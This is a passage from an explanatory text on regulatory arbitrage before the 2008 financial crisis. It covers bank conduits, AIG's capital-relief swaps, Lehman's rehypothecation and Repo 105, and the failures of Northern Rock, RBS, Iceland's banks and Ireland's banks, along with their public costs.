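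Alternatively, the bank keeps the loans and buys insurance on them from another bank. If a borrower defaults, the insuring bank pays, so the regulator treats the loans as a claim on that bank, with a weight of 20%. The requirement is then 8% of 20 million, or 1.6 million.

| How the bank holds 100 million of business loans | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| On its own books | 8 million |
| In a vehicle with the bank's promise, most of Europe under Basel I | 0 |
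| In a vehicle with the bank's promise, United States from July 2004 | 0.8 million |
| In a vehicle with the bank's promise, Spain or Portugal | 8 million |
| On its own books, insured by another bank | 1.6 million |

The borrowers are the same in every row, but the owners' return on their capital is five times as high with insurance as without it, before the insurer's fee.

Actual savings were a bit smaller. Vehicles typically had a second, stronger guarantee covering 5% to 10% of their assets, and a bank that provided it needed another 0.4 to 0.8 million in capital. Insurance usually covered only losses beyond a first slice, and a bank that kept that slice needed capital for it too.

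### Vehicles that borrowed for a month and lent for years

Bankers called these vehicles conduits. In January 2007 there were 301 of them, with debts of $1.24 trillion. A conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off and financed them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The buyers were mostly money market funds, which hold cash for savers and companies and want very safe investments. The conduit had to sell new paper to repay the old, so it could operate only while investors kept buying.

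Investors bought the paper because a bank guaranteed it. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay them whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required it to hold the full 8 million in capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay them unless the assets were already in default. Regulators reasoned that this protected investors only against a temporary shortage of buyers, so they required little or no capital for it.

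The weakness was the definition of default. Most banks defined it as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set threshold, both of which happen slowly. If bad news about the loans came out, investors would stop buying new paper and the old paper would fall due within weeks. The bank would then have to repay it in full long before any rating agency had downgraded the assets, so in practice the bank had promised to bear the losses.

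The rating agency Moody's openly explained in a 2003 guide, quoted by Acharya and colleagues, that a bank could finance its customers this way without "holding incremental regulatory capital".

American banks also faced a simpler limit based on total assets, with no risk weights. To meet it they had to keep their conduits off their books, which accountants would allow if somebody else bore the conduit's expected loss. Since past defaults had been rare, the expected loss was tiny. Banks sold outside investors notes covering roughly a thousandth of the assets and kept nearly all the risk of a bad year. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way.

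The growth of conduits tracked changes in the rules fairly closely. It stalled in late 2001, when the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, led American accounting authorities to review such vehicles. It resumed in late 2004, after bank regulators had confirmed the low charge. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years. The timing suggests that the rules affected growth, but credit of every kind was booming in those years.

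A better test is whether banks with less capital used conduits more, since they had the most to gain from avoiding the requirement. Acharya and colleagues studied 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets from 2000 to 2006. They compared each bank's conduit paper with its leverage ratio, which is its owners' money (equity) as a share of all its assets, not weighted for risk. Banks with a leverage ratio one standard deviation higher, or about 2.6 percentage points, had less paper with liquidity guarantees. The difference equalled 10.4% of their equity, which is large compared with the average of about 25%.

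The link with thin capital disappeared for conduits with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved the bank no capital. If weak banks had just liked conduits as investments, the link should have shown up for both kinds of conduit.

Regulators in Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital against assets in a conduit as against assets on their own books, and Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. This is also what one would expect if banks elsewhere set up conduits to save capital, though two countries are a small sample and their banks may have differed from others in other ways.

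It is less clear how much of the growth was due to arbitrage. An earlier draft of *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* called it "the main motive" for setting up conduits, while the published version calls it "an important motive". The softer wording seems right, because investors also had a strong demand for the commercial paper that conduits sold. In *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?*, Acharya and Schnabl found that banks in both trade-surplus and trade-deficit countries created this paper and sold it mainly to American money market funds.

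Banks could do all of this without moving to a financial centre. The capital saving came from how the sponsoring bank's home authority treated the bank's guarantee, and the rule was lenient in New York and Frankfurt as well as in London. A hub could still attract some of the work. Sachsen LB, a state-owned bank from eastern Germany, ran a conduit called Ormond Quay from a subsidiary in Dublin, but the promise to support it came from Germany.

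On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value the securities. Within a day the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight borrowing jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and by December their outstanding paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Banks had to take the assets back or find the money themselves, as they had promised. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had sponsored $68.6 billion of this paper, more than twice its core capital of $31.2 billion.

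Outside investors lost very little. Only 2.5% of the paper went into default by the end of 2008, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Their data show directly that the losses stayed with the banks, although the rule had required almost no capital, as if the banks would not bear such losses.

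### AIG's insurance for European banks

The insurance route depended heavily on one company, American International Group (AIG). AIG was the world's largest insurer, with more than $1 trillion of assets and, until 2005, the highest possible credit rating. In 1987 it set up a unit, AIG Financial Products, which did much of its business from London and owned a licensed bank in Paris, Banque AIG. From 1998 the unit sold credit default swaps, in which the seller receives regular payments and in return covers the buyer's losses if a loan or bond defaults.

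European banks bought swaps from Banque AIG to cover their mortgages and business loans. Because Banque AIG had a French banking licence, a claim on it carried the 20% risk weight. But it passed all the risk on to AIG Financial Products, whose obligations the parent company guaranteed. The banks' protection therefore depended on an American insurer that had never had to meet bank capital rules.

The Congressional Oversight Panel, which the US Congress created to oversee the bailouts, reported in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) that the unit's credit default swaps covered $527 billion of debt at their peak in 2007. The unit had sold $149 billion of the swaps for other purposes, which leaves about $378 billion used mainly to lower banks' capital requirements.

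By October 2008 such swaps covered about $250 billion. The Royal Gazette's *AIG rescue spared banks from $16b raise* lists the panel's estimates of the capital each bank would have had to replace if AIG had failed. ABN Amro would have had to replace the most, $3.5 billion, and the total was about $16 billion. Jonathan Hatcher, an analyst and former bank examiner, called the trade "point-blank regulatory arbitrage".

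The worked example gives the same total. Insuring $100 million of business loans cuts the capital a bank must hold from $8 million to $1.6 million, saving $6.4 million, and 6.4% of $250 billion is $16 billion. This is probably too high, because much of what AIG insured was home mortgages, which needed only $4 million per $100 million uninsured, so insuring them saved $2.4 million.

Danske Bank's objection also suggests that the panel's figures were too high. The panel estimated that the bank had saved $2.1 billion in capital by insuring its mortgages, but the bank put the saving at about $770 million, or 37% of that. The lower risk weight on mortgages would explain nearly the whole difference, because it reduces the saving from 6.4% of the loans' value to 2.4%, which is 37.5% as much. In March 2010 about 60% of the insured assets were home loans. If the mix was similar in 2008, the saving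 for all the banks together was nearer $10 billion.

Different contracts brought AIG down. They covered collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of other debts, in this case largely American subprime mortgages. AIG Financial Products had about 44,000 derivatives contracts, and 125 of them caused most of its losses. AIG had to hand over cash as collateral whenever the market price of the insured securities fell far enough or its own credit rating dropped, so it ran out of cash before the securities had defaulted. In August 2007 the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, had told investors that it was hard, "without being flippant", to imagine losing a dollar on the contracts.

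On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers failed, the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and its customers demanded more cash. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion. Government support eventually reached $182 billion.

### Who supervised AIG

AIG's insurance companies answered to regulators in every American state and in more than 100 other countries, but only the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, had authority over the whole group. It gained this authority in 2000, when it licensed AIG to open a savings bank. The bank held 0.14% of AIG's assets, and the agency saw its job mainly as protecting the bank from the rest of the group. Also in 2000, Congress exempted credit default swaps from oversight by the securities and commodities regulators.

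The agency's staff told the panel that the swaps were outside their authority. Edward Liddy, whom the government installed as AIG's chief executive, testified that the swaps were "absolutely, positively" in a company the agency regulated. The panel agreed with Liddy that the agency had the power and the duty to act.

British and French regulators relied on the Office of Thrift Supervision. European rules let authorities leave a foreign financial group's supervision to its home regulator if they judged that regulator equivalent to their own. In January 2007 the French banking commission judged the agency equivalent, which exempted AIG Financial Products from British and European oversight except where its business involved Banque AIG. But AIG had stopped taking on new subprime contracts at the end of 2005, apart from a few it had already agreed to, so this decision cannot explain why it sold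 them.

The AIG case is weaker evidence against light supervision than it first appears. The panel thought it unlikely that a better regulatory structure would have prevented risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had different supervisors and also trusted the ratings of mortgage securities. AIG also lost heavily through its American life insurers, which were under ordinary state supervision. They lent out their securities and invested the cash they received in mortgage bonds. The panel thought the swaps from London were enough to sink AIG by themselves, but the lending programme made a private rescue much harder.

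In AIG's rescue, the American government carried the risk and much of the benefit went to Europe, the reverse of the usual fear that a hub attracts the business and foreigners suffer the losses. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) noted that French and German banks were among the biggest beneficiaries, while the United States bore the entire $70 billion risk of one part of the support. By the end of 2012 the American authorities had recovered their money with a profit, though two years earlier the panel had been far from sure that they would.

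### Lehman's clients in London

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had a large London subsidiary called Lehman Brothers International (Europe). Its businesses included prime brokerage, which means lending to hedge funds and holding their securities as collateral. A prime broker can often use those securities as collateral for its own borrowing, a practice called rehypothecation. This makes the broker's funding cheaper, and it can pass some of the saving on to the fund.

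American rules limit a broker's reuse of a client's pledged securities to 140% of what the client owes, while Britain had no limit. *Deleveraging After Lehman* (Singh and Aitken, 2009) gives the example of a hedge fund that pledges $500 of securities and borrows $200. Its broker could reuse at most $280 of the securities in New York but all $500 in London. The last row of the table adds what the fund could lose if its broker failed and the reused securities never came back, after subtracting the $200 the fund would no longer have to repay.

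| | New York | London |
|---|---|---|
| Securities the fund pledges | $500 | $500 |
| Loan from the broker | $200 | $200 |
| Most that the broker may reuse | $280 | $500 |
| Most that the fund could lose | $80 | $300 |

A fund would accept the worse position in London because it could borrow more there, and more cheaply. Singh, an IMF economist, and Aitken, a banker at UBS, thought the absence of the American cap was a key reason hedge funds had chosen to finance themselves in Europe. This explanation fitted what people in the market had told them, but they did not measure how many funds had moved for that reason.

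When Lehman failed, the administrators of its London arm froze clients' accounts. *Lehman's Hedge Fund Clients Face Hefty Collateral Bill* (Burroughes, 2008) reports that about 3,500 active clients had some $45 billion of securities there. The Independent reported an estimate that Lehman had reused $22 billion of its clients' assets. Under English law, clients whose securities had been reused might no longer own them, and would then have to claim alongside Lehman's ordinary creditors. American clients kept their ownership and were covered by a law written for broker failures. A week after the collapse, the High Court in London refused to order the return of one fund's assets, even though its contract indicated that Lehman could not reuse them.

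The law left these professional clients free to bargain. Brevan Howard, a large hedge fund manager, limited its brokers' right to reuse its securities and moved spare cash to accounts elsewhere. *What is rehypothecation of collateral?*, published by the bond market association ICMA, suggests that other clients may not have fully understood the practice. It also notes that many other markets had no cap on reuse, so London was not unusual in this respect, although a great many of the clients were there.

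After September 2008, funds quickly changed their minds about letting brokers reuse their collateral. The collateral that Morgan Stanley could reuse fell from $877 billion in August to $294 billion in November. Singh and Aitken noted that this made funds safer if their brokers failed, but left the whole system with less to borrow against.

American supervisors could not easily see how much their banks borrowed this way. In a later paper, *The (Sizable) Role of Rehypothecation in the Shadow Banking System* (2010), Singh and Aitken counted the reuse of collateral and concluded that lending outside the traditional banking system had been at least 50% larger than earlier estimates. They recommended that supervisors of global banks learn more about the funding those banks receive through other jurisdictions.

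### Repo 105

Lehman also used its London subsidiary to make its debts look smaller. It did this with a variant of the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which a firm sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. A repo is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral, and companies normally record it as one.

Suppose a firm has $400 of assets and $16 of its owners' money, so its assets are 25 times its capital. If it raises $40 through an ordinary repo and uses the cash to repay other debts, the securities stay on its books, so its assets stay at $400 and the ratio at 25. If it can record the repo as a true sale, the securities leave its books, its assets fall to $360, and the ratio falls to 22.5. A few days later it borrows $40 to buy the securities back, and the ratio returns to 25.

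Lehman called its version Repo 105 because it handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received. It used these transactions most heavily at the end of each quarter, just before it published its figures. They removed $38.6 billion from its reported balance sheet at the end of 2007, $49.1 billion in the first quarter of 2008 and $50.4 billion in the second, although its internal limit was $25 billion. Lehman did not tell investors or its board about them. Martin Kelly, its global financial controller, believed that the transactions had no substance and warned two successive finance chiefs about the danger to the firm's reputation.

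To record a sale, Lehman needed a lawyer's opinion that it had really sold the securities. It couldn't find an American law firm that would give one, but the London firm Linklaters did so under English law. According to Linklaters (2006), a sale requires the seller to intend to transfer its whole interest in the asset, and a promise to buy back equivalent securities later does not necessarily prevent that. When Lehman's American companies wanted to use Repo 105, they first sent their securities to the London subsidiary, which carried out the transaction for them.

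Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, made all this public in a 2,200-page report in 2010. According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, there was no suggestion that Linklaters had broken UK law. British supervisors do not seem to have given Lehman special leniency either. Lehman used a definition of "sale" from English property law in its American accounts, which is close to the gap Partnoy described between substance and legal treatment. The accounting misled investors and rating agencies, but Lehman's property investments would have been just as bad without it.

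### Did lending itself move abroad?

Regulatory arbitrage can move an activity to another office or bank that operates under a looser rule. It can also relabel the activity, so that a looser rule applies on paper while the same bank bears much the same risk. Hedge funds that took their accounts to London were moving activity. Conduits relabelled it, as did Repo 105, even though its paperwork went through London. AIG's capital swaps were mostly relabelling too, because the loans stayed where they were and a French banking licence lowered their risk weight, but the swaps did transfer the risk of severe losses to AIG.

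The best evidence on whether banks moved business toward looser rules comes from Houston, Lin and Ma (2012). *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* used data on lending from 26 countries to 120 others in the decade or so before the crisis to test whether banks lent more when the gap in regulatory strictness between two countries was larger. Banks sent more money to countries with fewer rules than their own, and the effect was considerably stronger when the destination was a developed country with secure property and creditor rights. Lax rules on their own did not attract large amounts of money, which fits what drew firms to London.

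Lightly regulated countries may attract loans for other reasons, such as faster growth, which makes comparisons between countries difficult. *"When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play"* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) partly avoids this problem by looking at individual borrowers. It covers 155 banks that lent to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, where banks from many home countries operated side by side. Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities or higher minimum capital requirements at home tended to have lower lending standards abroad, especially when their home authority supervised them less effectively.

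That finding complicates the simple version of the race to the bottom, because it suggests that strict rules at home can push risk abroad. It also suggests that a home authority can limit the damage without loosening its rules, by monitoring its banks' foreign lending.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) has the cleanest comparison, using banks in London. The FSA and its predecessor set a capital requirement for each bank they supervised and changed it from time to time. These requirements applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches, which, like Landsbanki's, answered to their home authorities. The paper could therefore compare how the two groups of banks in the same city responded when the British regulator raised requirements.

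The banks with higher requirements lent less, and the foreign branches lent more, making up for about a third of the reduction. If the regulated banks cut their lending by £30 million, for instance, borrowers got about £10 million of it from a branch, and lending fell by about £20 million overall. This leak was quite large, but the tighter requirement kept most of its effect. Borrowers could get loans under the looser rule without leaving London.

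### Which kind was larger

The evidence from before 2008 suggests that more risky business was relabelled than moved elsewhere. Conduits alone held over $1.2 trillion, most of it with guarantees that sharply reduced banks' capital requirements but left the risk with the banks. AIG's capital swaps covered several hundred billion dollars more. Studies of business moving elsewhere found that it only partly offset tighter rules. In the best-designed one, about two-thirds of a tighter requirement's effect on lending remained.

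This ranking is somewhat uncertain. The conduit figure is a stock of assets, and not all of them would have been on banks' books without the saving. The studies of lending measure how strongly banks respond to a difference in rules, not the total business that moved. No one has worked out how much of the hedge funds' business was in London because of unlimited reuse. If most of it was, the gap between the two kinds would narrow.

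Still, there is good reason to expect firms to relabel their business more often than they move it. Relabelling takes a contract and a legal opinion, while moving takes staff, customers, a licence and usually years. This partly explains why companies do not relocate more often to escape regulation, since many of them can escape it where they are. A government that watches only for banks or AI developers leaving will miss relabelling.

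The claim that risky activity gathers where the rules are loosest holds up if it includes activity moved to a different line in the same bank's accounts. Moves between countries and relabelling within a bank call for different responses. No single country can stop lending from moving to a branch that answers to a foreign authority, and the Basel Committee existed partly to deal with that problem. A country can more easily stop relabelling by itself. Spain and Portugal did so for conduits by requiring the same capital for the same risk, whoever's name was on the loans. The FSA's Turner Review took the same view, recommending that supervision follow "economic substance not legal form".

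Closing that gap did not make Spain's banks safe. Its savings banks lent heavily to property developers and home buyers during the boom, and in 2012 the government had to borrow about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue the worst of them.

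## 2007 to 2010: what failed, who paid, and how much light supervision was to blame

On 13 September 2007 news broke that the Bank of England had agreed to lend to Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, and savers queued outside its branches. Britain had not seen a bank run like it for well over a century. Most of Northern Rock's borrowers were paying their mortgages on time, but retail deposits supplied only about a quarter of its funding. It raised the rest by selling bundles of mortgages to investors and borrowing from other institutions, so it constantly needed new money. Hardly anyone would provide it after 9 August, when the market for conduits' commercial paper froze. The run lasted until the government guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits on 17 September.

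### Northern Rock: a supervisor that neglected its own method

The FSA asked its internal auditors to examine how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), an FSA panel decided in early 2006 that the bank deserved the lightest regime available and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three. The FSA also gave the bank no list of actions to reduce its risks. Its supervisors therefore depended on regular meetings with the bank's managers, but they held only eight in those 31 months, and responsibility for the bank passed between three FSA departments. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had 25 such meetings a year in 2005 and 2006.

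The Independent reported that the auditors had listed four failings. Supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers about the danger that changing markets posed to its business model. FSA managers had not checked the supervisors' work properly, too few people supervised the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it held. In June 2007 the FSA had approved the models that Northern Rock would use to calculate its capital requirement under Basel II. The models lowered the requirement, and in July the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend.

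The FSA published a summary of the audit in March 2008. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, its board promised better supervision and reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation. The FSA also said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. That may well be true, though it was also convenient for the FSA to say. Northern Rock ran short of cash before it ran short of capital, and the FSA had made liquidity a low priority for every bank, so even a supervisor who attended every meeting might have asked mostly about things other than liquidity.

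Taxpayers took a large risk on Northern Rock, but the government recovered its loans over the following decade. The bank's shareholders got nothing. According to the National Audit Office (NAO 2009), which audits government spending, the Bank of England lent more in October 2007, with the Treasury promising to cover its losses, and the Treasury widened its guarantees over the next two months. No private bidder could raise the money to buy Northern Rock on acceptable terms, so the government nationalised it in February 2008, which the NAO thought offered taxpayers the best protection. The NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* also notes that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had identified gaps in 2004 in their plans for a failing bank and had not treated the work as a priority.

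### RBS: the method followed, and the bank lost anyway

RBS is a better test of light-touch supervision because its supervisors mostly did what the FSA asked of them. In its December 2011 report on the failure, the FSA's review team found that they had made only one serious lapse, which was not confirming the bank's exact capital position in March 2008. The team otherwise blamed the FSA's approach and the senior managers who had designed it.

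By the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people and operated in more than 50 countries. The FSA's team for the whole group was the size of a small office:

| Date | People on the RBS team |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

The team shrank partly because the FSA's leaders had chosen to have "fewer, better staff". In February 2007 the FSA merged it with the Barclays team under a single manager, and the 2007 and 2008 figures count half of the merged team. One person then covered the investment banking arms of both banks. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA did not fill the job until the end of April 2008. In the meantime a colleague covered RBS's investment bank on top of other duties, while RBS completed what was then the largest bank takeover ever.

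Even so, in 2005 the supervisors identified the biggest danger, the size and rapid growth of RBS's commercial property lending, as a key risk. They considered capping the bank's commercial lending but decided that growth targets were for its board to set, and they did not raise its capital requirement either. They asked RBS to improve its stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe downturn. Progress was slow, and the supervisors did not reconsider a cap.

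As was common practice, FSA supervisors also sent RBS's chief executive, Fred Goodwin, a draft of their 2005 letter to his board, and he asked for changes. The review team thought the supervisors should have refused two of them, one of which may have made the board less aware of how worried the FSA was about the bank's corporate lending. By 2007 the FSA had cut its list of matters for RBS to address from 42 to 16, because it trusted the bank's controls more.

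Between 2007 and 2010, RBS wrote off £32.5 billion of loans and advances, particularly in commercial property. The FSA had considered capping commercial property lending two years before the crisis began. RBS lost less, £17.7 billion, on credit trading, the business usually associated with the crisis.

The other great mistake was the takeover of ABN Amro, the Dutch bank with the large conduits and the AIG swaps, by three banks led by RBS. ABN Amro resisted the bid, so RBS could not examine its books properly. In April 2007 RBS received "two lever arch folders and a CD". It paid mostly with borrowed money, much of it short-term. The FSA had no legal duty to approve the bid and set up no special team to study it. It wrote to RBS's board that October, just after the deal closed, but left the risks of the takeover for a later review that never took place.

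After Lehman failed, RBS could borrow little except overnight, and on 7 October 2008 it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

### How the FSA divided the blame

The FSA's review team considered supervision a less significant cause of RBS's failure than the capital rules, which regulators had agreed internationally. To show how weak those rules were, it recalculated RBS's position at the end of 2007 using the stricter Basel III definitions from 2010. RBS's common equity, the best-quality capital, would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The new minimum is 4.5%, and the largest banks need at least 9.5% in normal times to pay dividends freely. Under Basel III, RBS could not have paid a dividend at any time from 2005 or launched its bid for ABN Amro.

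This calculation assumes that RBS would have made the same loans under stricter rules, which it probably would not have. It does show that RBS met the old requirement with very little capital to absorb losses. But the FSA was judging its own conduct, and an international standard is easy to blame. The standard was only a minimum, and the FSA could set a higher requirement for an individual bank, as it had for others. Its staff chose not to for RBS. The light-touch approach was a large part of why the FSA seldom went above the minimum.

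The pressure from ministers reached the FSA's board, which had seen McCarthy's letter to Blair and did not object. In April 2007 the NAO gave the FSA a favourable review, which Ed Balls welcomed as good for the competitiveness of British finance. Turner later told a parliamentary committee that ministers had pressed for a light touch and that adopting it had been a mistake, according to *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*. But former board members told the review team that they had also believed the financial system had become safer.

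### Counting the cost of RBS

The British government put £45.5 billion into RBS and sold its last shares on 30 May 2025. The UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*, named after the bank's new title, gives the final account:

| | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Put in, 2008 and 2009 | 45.5 |
| Received from selling shares | 24.8 |
| Received in dividends | 4.9 |
| Received in fees and other payments | 5.3 |
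| Shortfall | 10.5 |

The shortfall understates the cost of the rescue to public finances because it leaves out the interest on money the government had tied up for almost 17 years. It also leaves out the harm that the collapse of a bank with 40 million customers would have done, and the government regards the rescue as worthwhile because it prevented that harm.

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, define the gross fiscal cost of a banking crisis as what a government spends on restructuring its financial sector, mostly by giving banks capital. The net cost subtracts what the government later recovers. They mainly use the gross cost because recoveries take so long. For RBS the gross cost was £45.5 billion, about 3% of a year's national income, and the net cost was less than a quarter of that. Neither figure includes lost jobs and output. Across the 164 banking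 crises since 1970 in their data, rich countries tended to have lower fiscal costs than poor ones but larger losses of output.

### Iceland: a banking system nine times the size of the economy

Iceland's parliament, the Althing, lifted bank secrecy for its Special Investigation Commission, giving it access that few other inquiries into the crisis had. The three commissioners read loan files, tax returns and the minutes of lending committees. One of them, the economist Sigríður Benediktsdóttir, later used the commission's data in a paper she co-wrote. *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017) shows that the assets of the three largest banks grew from 100% of national income in 1998 to 900% in 2008. Switzerland came second, with banks about eight times the size of its economy, but it had taken three centuries to reach that size.

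Iceland's government wanted this growth. It had privatised the banks, aimed to make the country an international financial centre, and generally believed that bankers were the best people to regulate banks. Benediktsdóttir and her co-authors stress that this view was common elsewhere, but no other country combined it with such large banks and such a small state. Losing a tenth of the banks' assets would have meant a loss equal to 90% of a year's national income.

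The supervisors knew very little about where the money had gone. About a fifth of the banks' €85 billion of loans went to six groups of connected borrowers, who held their businesses through webs of holding companies. One bank had lent about €1.5 billion to two of its main owners, who had put in only about €35 million of their own money when they bought the bank five years earlier.

The banks reported more capital than international rules required, even as they failed. Some of that capital was worthless, because the banks had lent investors the money to buy the banks' own shares and accepted those shares as the only collateral. For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $10 of capital might lend $3 to an investor who uses it to buy new shares in the bank. The bank then reports $13 of capital against $103 of assets, which raises its capital ratio from 10% to 12.6%. If the bank gets into trouble,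 its shares fall, the investor cannot repay, and the extra $3 disappears just when the bank needs it.

The Icelandic banks used a similar trick to borrow from central banks. Two banks would swap bonds they had issued, and each would use the other's bond as collateral for a loan. If one bank failed, the others would probably fail too, so the collateral was nearly useless. Partly through such swaps, the banks borrowed more than €6 billion from the European Central Bank and the Central Bank of Iceland.

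In 2006 analysts at Danske Bank, Merrill Lynch and the rating agency Fitch warned about Iceland's banks or its foreign debts. Bond investors became wary, and the banks looked for money elsewhere. Landsbanki began offering online savings accounts called Icesave in Britain that October and in the Netherlands in May 2008. It offered high interest rates and took the deposits through branches, which Iceland supervised.

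Iceland's three big banks all failed within a week in October 2008. A parliamentary commission later concluded that three ministers, the three governors of the central bank and the head of the financial supervisor had been negligent. Prosecutors brought cases against the chief executives of all three banks.

### Icesave and the limit of a home country's promise

The Icelandic banks' internet deposits in Britain and the Netherlands peaked at about €10 billion, roughly three-quarters of Iceland's annual national income. European rules required Iceland to have a scheme that insured savers up to about €20,000 each, including those at foreign branches, but the scheme had nowhere near enough money. An emergency law gave deposits priority over the banks' other debts. The government moved domestic deposits into new state-owned banks and left foreign deposits in the failed ones.

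The British and Dutch authorities compensated their own savers and sought repayment from Iceland. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which rules on European market law for Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, decided in Iceland's favour. It held that the rules required a state to set up a deposit insurance scheme and supervise it properly, but not to pay out of its own funds if a crisis on that scale overwhelmed the scheme.

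The ruling meant that Icelandic taxpayers did not have to pay, although Iceland's supervisor and its insurance fund had both failed foreign savers. The British and Dutch authorities still recovered what they had advanced, through the sale of Landsbanki's assets. Britain received its last payment in January 2016.

The FSA saw some of the danger before the collapse, and in 2008 it pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary. That would have put the deposits under British control, but the bank failed before doing so. A subsidiary would not have fully solved the problem, though. Kaupthing, Iceland's largest bank, took British savings through a subsidiary that the FSA supervised. That subsidiary failed the same week, and British authorities again had to protect the savers.

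Most of the losses fell on the banks' foreign lenders, who ranked behind depositors. This also helps explain why estimates of Iceland's fiscal cost vary so widely. The IMF's 2012 figures were 44% of national income gross and about 20% net. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues now put the net cost at about 5%, and consider it plausible that the state made a small gain. One reason for the difference is that the failed banks' estates made large "stability contributions" to the state, money that would otherwise have gone to the banks' creditors, many of them abroad.

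Icelanders still suffered, as output fell by more than 10% and disposable income by about 20%. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues calculate that this loss of output was about average for a banking crisis, which is surprising given the size of the banks. One explanation is that foreigners bore so much of the banks' losses.

### Ireland: property at home, public bonds abroad

The Irish regulator supervised two banking industries with little in common, the international firms in Dublin's financial centre and the domestic banks. The domestic banks lent to Irish home buyers and developers, increasingly with money borrowed abroad. Their net foreign borrowing rose from about 10% of national income at the end of 2003 to over 60% by early 2008.

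The domestic banks caused the Irish disaster. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) reported on the official inquiry into regulation from 2003 to 2008, led by Patrick Honohan, an economist who had become governor of the central bank in 2009. The Irish Times' *Main points of Honohan report* quotes his conclusion that there had been a "major failure" of bank regulation, which he attributed to the system as a whole. Anglo Irish Bank, a lender to property developers, and Irish Nationwide, a building society, were already "on the road towards insolvency" before Lehman collapsed, and Honohan rejected the idea that a shortage of foreign money had brought down sound banks.

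Two other inquiries agreed on the main points. In their preliminary report, Klaus Regling and Max Watson thought the crisis was in crucial ways "home-made", although global conditions had contributed (*The Regling-Watson Report*, Social Justice Ireland). A parliamentary committee's report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (Oireachtas, January 2016), describes the regulator's approach as principles-based, "light touch" and non-intrusive. The central bank underestimated the risks, and nearly everyone in authority accepted without serious testing that property prices would have a "soft landing". The government had also relied on temporary property taxes to fund long-term spending, so its finances collapsed along with the banks.

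On 30 September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed the main domestic banks' debts, which were worth more than twice the country's annual output. It eventually put about €64 billion into the banks, more than half of it into Anglo Irish and Irish Nationwide, and in 2010 it needed loans from the IMF and its European partners. According to *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises* (2017), the gross cost exceeded 40% of national income, as in Iceland, and public debt rose by more than 70% of national income in five years. The guarantee, which Iceland could not have afforded, protected most of the banks' lenders, many of them foreign, by moving their losses onto Irish taxpayers.

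The largest failure in the international centre cost Irish taxpayers very little. Depfa, originally a German bank, had moved its headquarters to Dublin in 2002. It made long-term, low-margin loans to governments and public authorities around the world and funded them with short-term borrowing. Hypo Real Estate, a property lender in Munich, bought it in October 2007. When Lehman failed a year later, Depfa could no longer renew its borrowing, and its troubles brought down its new owner. Germany's government and banks arranged €50 billion of emergency credit for the group. Government guarantees later passed €100 billion, and Germany nationalised the group in 2009. Sachsen LB's Dublin conduit failed in the same way on a smaller scale, and the state of Saxony had to guarantee €2.75 billion of possible losses.

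Depfa took much the same risk as Northern Rock but lent to safer borrowers. Because it held an Irish licence, the Irish regulator was responsible for its solvency, while the German authorities were responsible for the group.

Ireland's own losses are therefore hard to blame directly on its hub strategy. Developers in Cork did not borrow from Anglo Irish because of a tax scheme for fund managers in the Dublin docklands. The hub may have contributed indirectly, because the same authority oversaw it and the domestic banks, and the central bank had a legal duty to promote Irish finance. A regulator used to reassuring foreign firms may find it harder to confront local ones. But a property boom, an untested belief in a soft landing and close ties between bankers and politicians could have produced the same lending in a country with no financial centre.

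### Whose taxpayers paid

The licence alone did not determine who paid for a failure:

| Bank | Home authority | Parent's country | Where the public cost fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | UK | UK | UK, which recovered its loans |
| RBS | UK | UK | UK, about £10.5 billion |
| Landsbanki (Icesave) | Iceland | Iceland | UK and the Netherlands, until the bank's assets repaid them |
| Anglo Irish and Irish Nationwide | Ireland | Ireland | Ireland, about €35 billion |
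| Depfa | Ireland | Germany | Germany |

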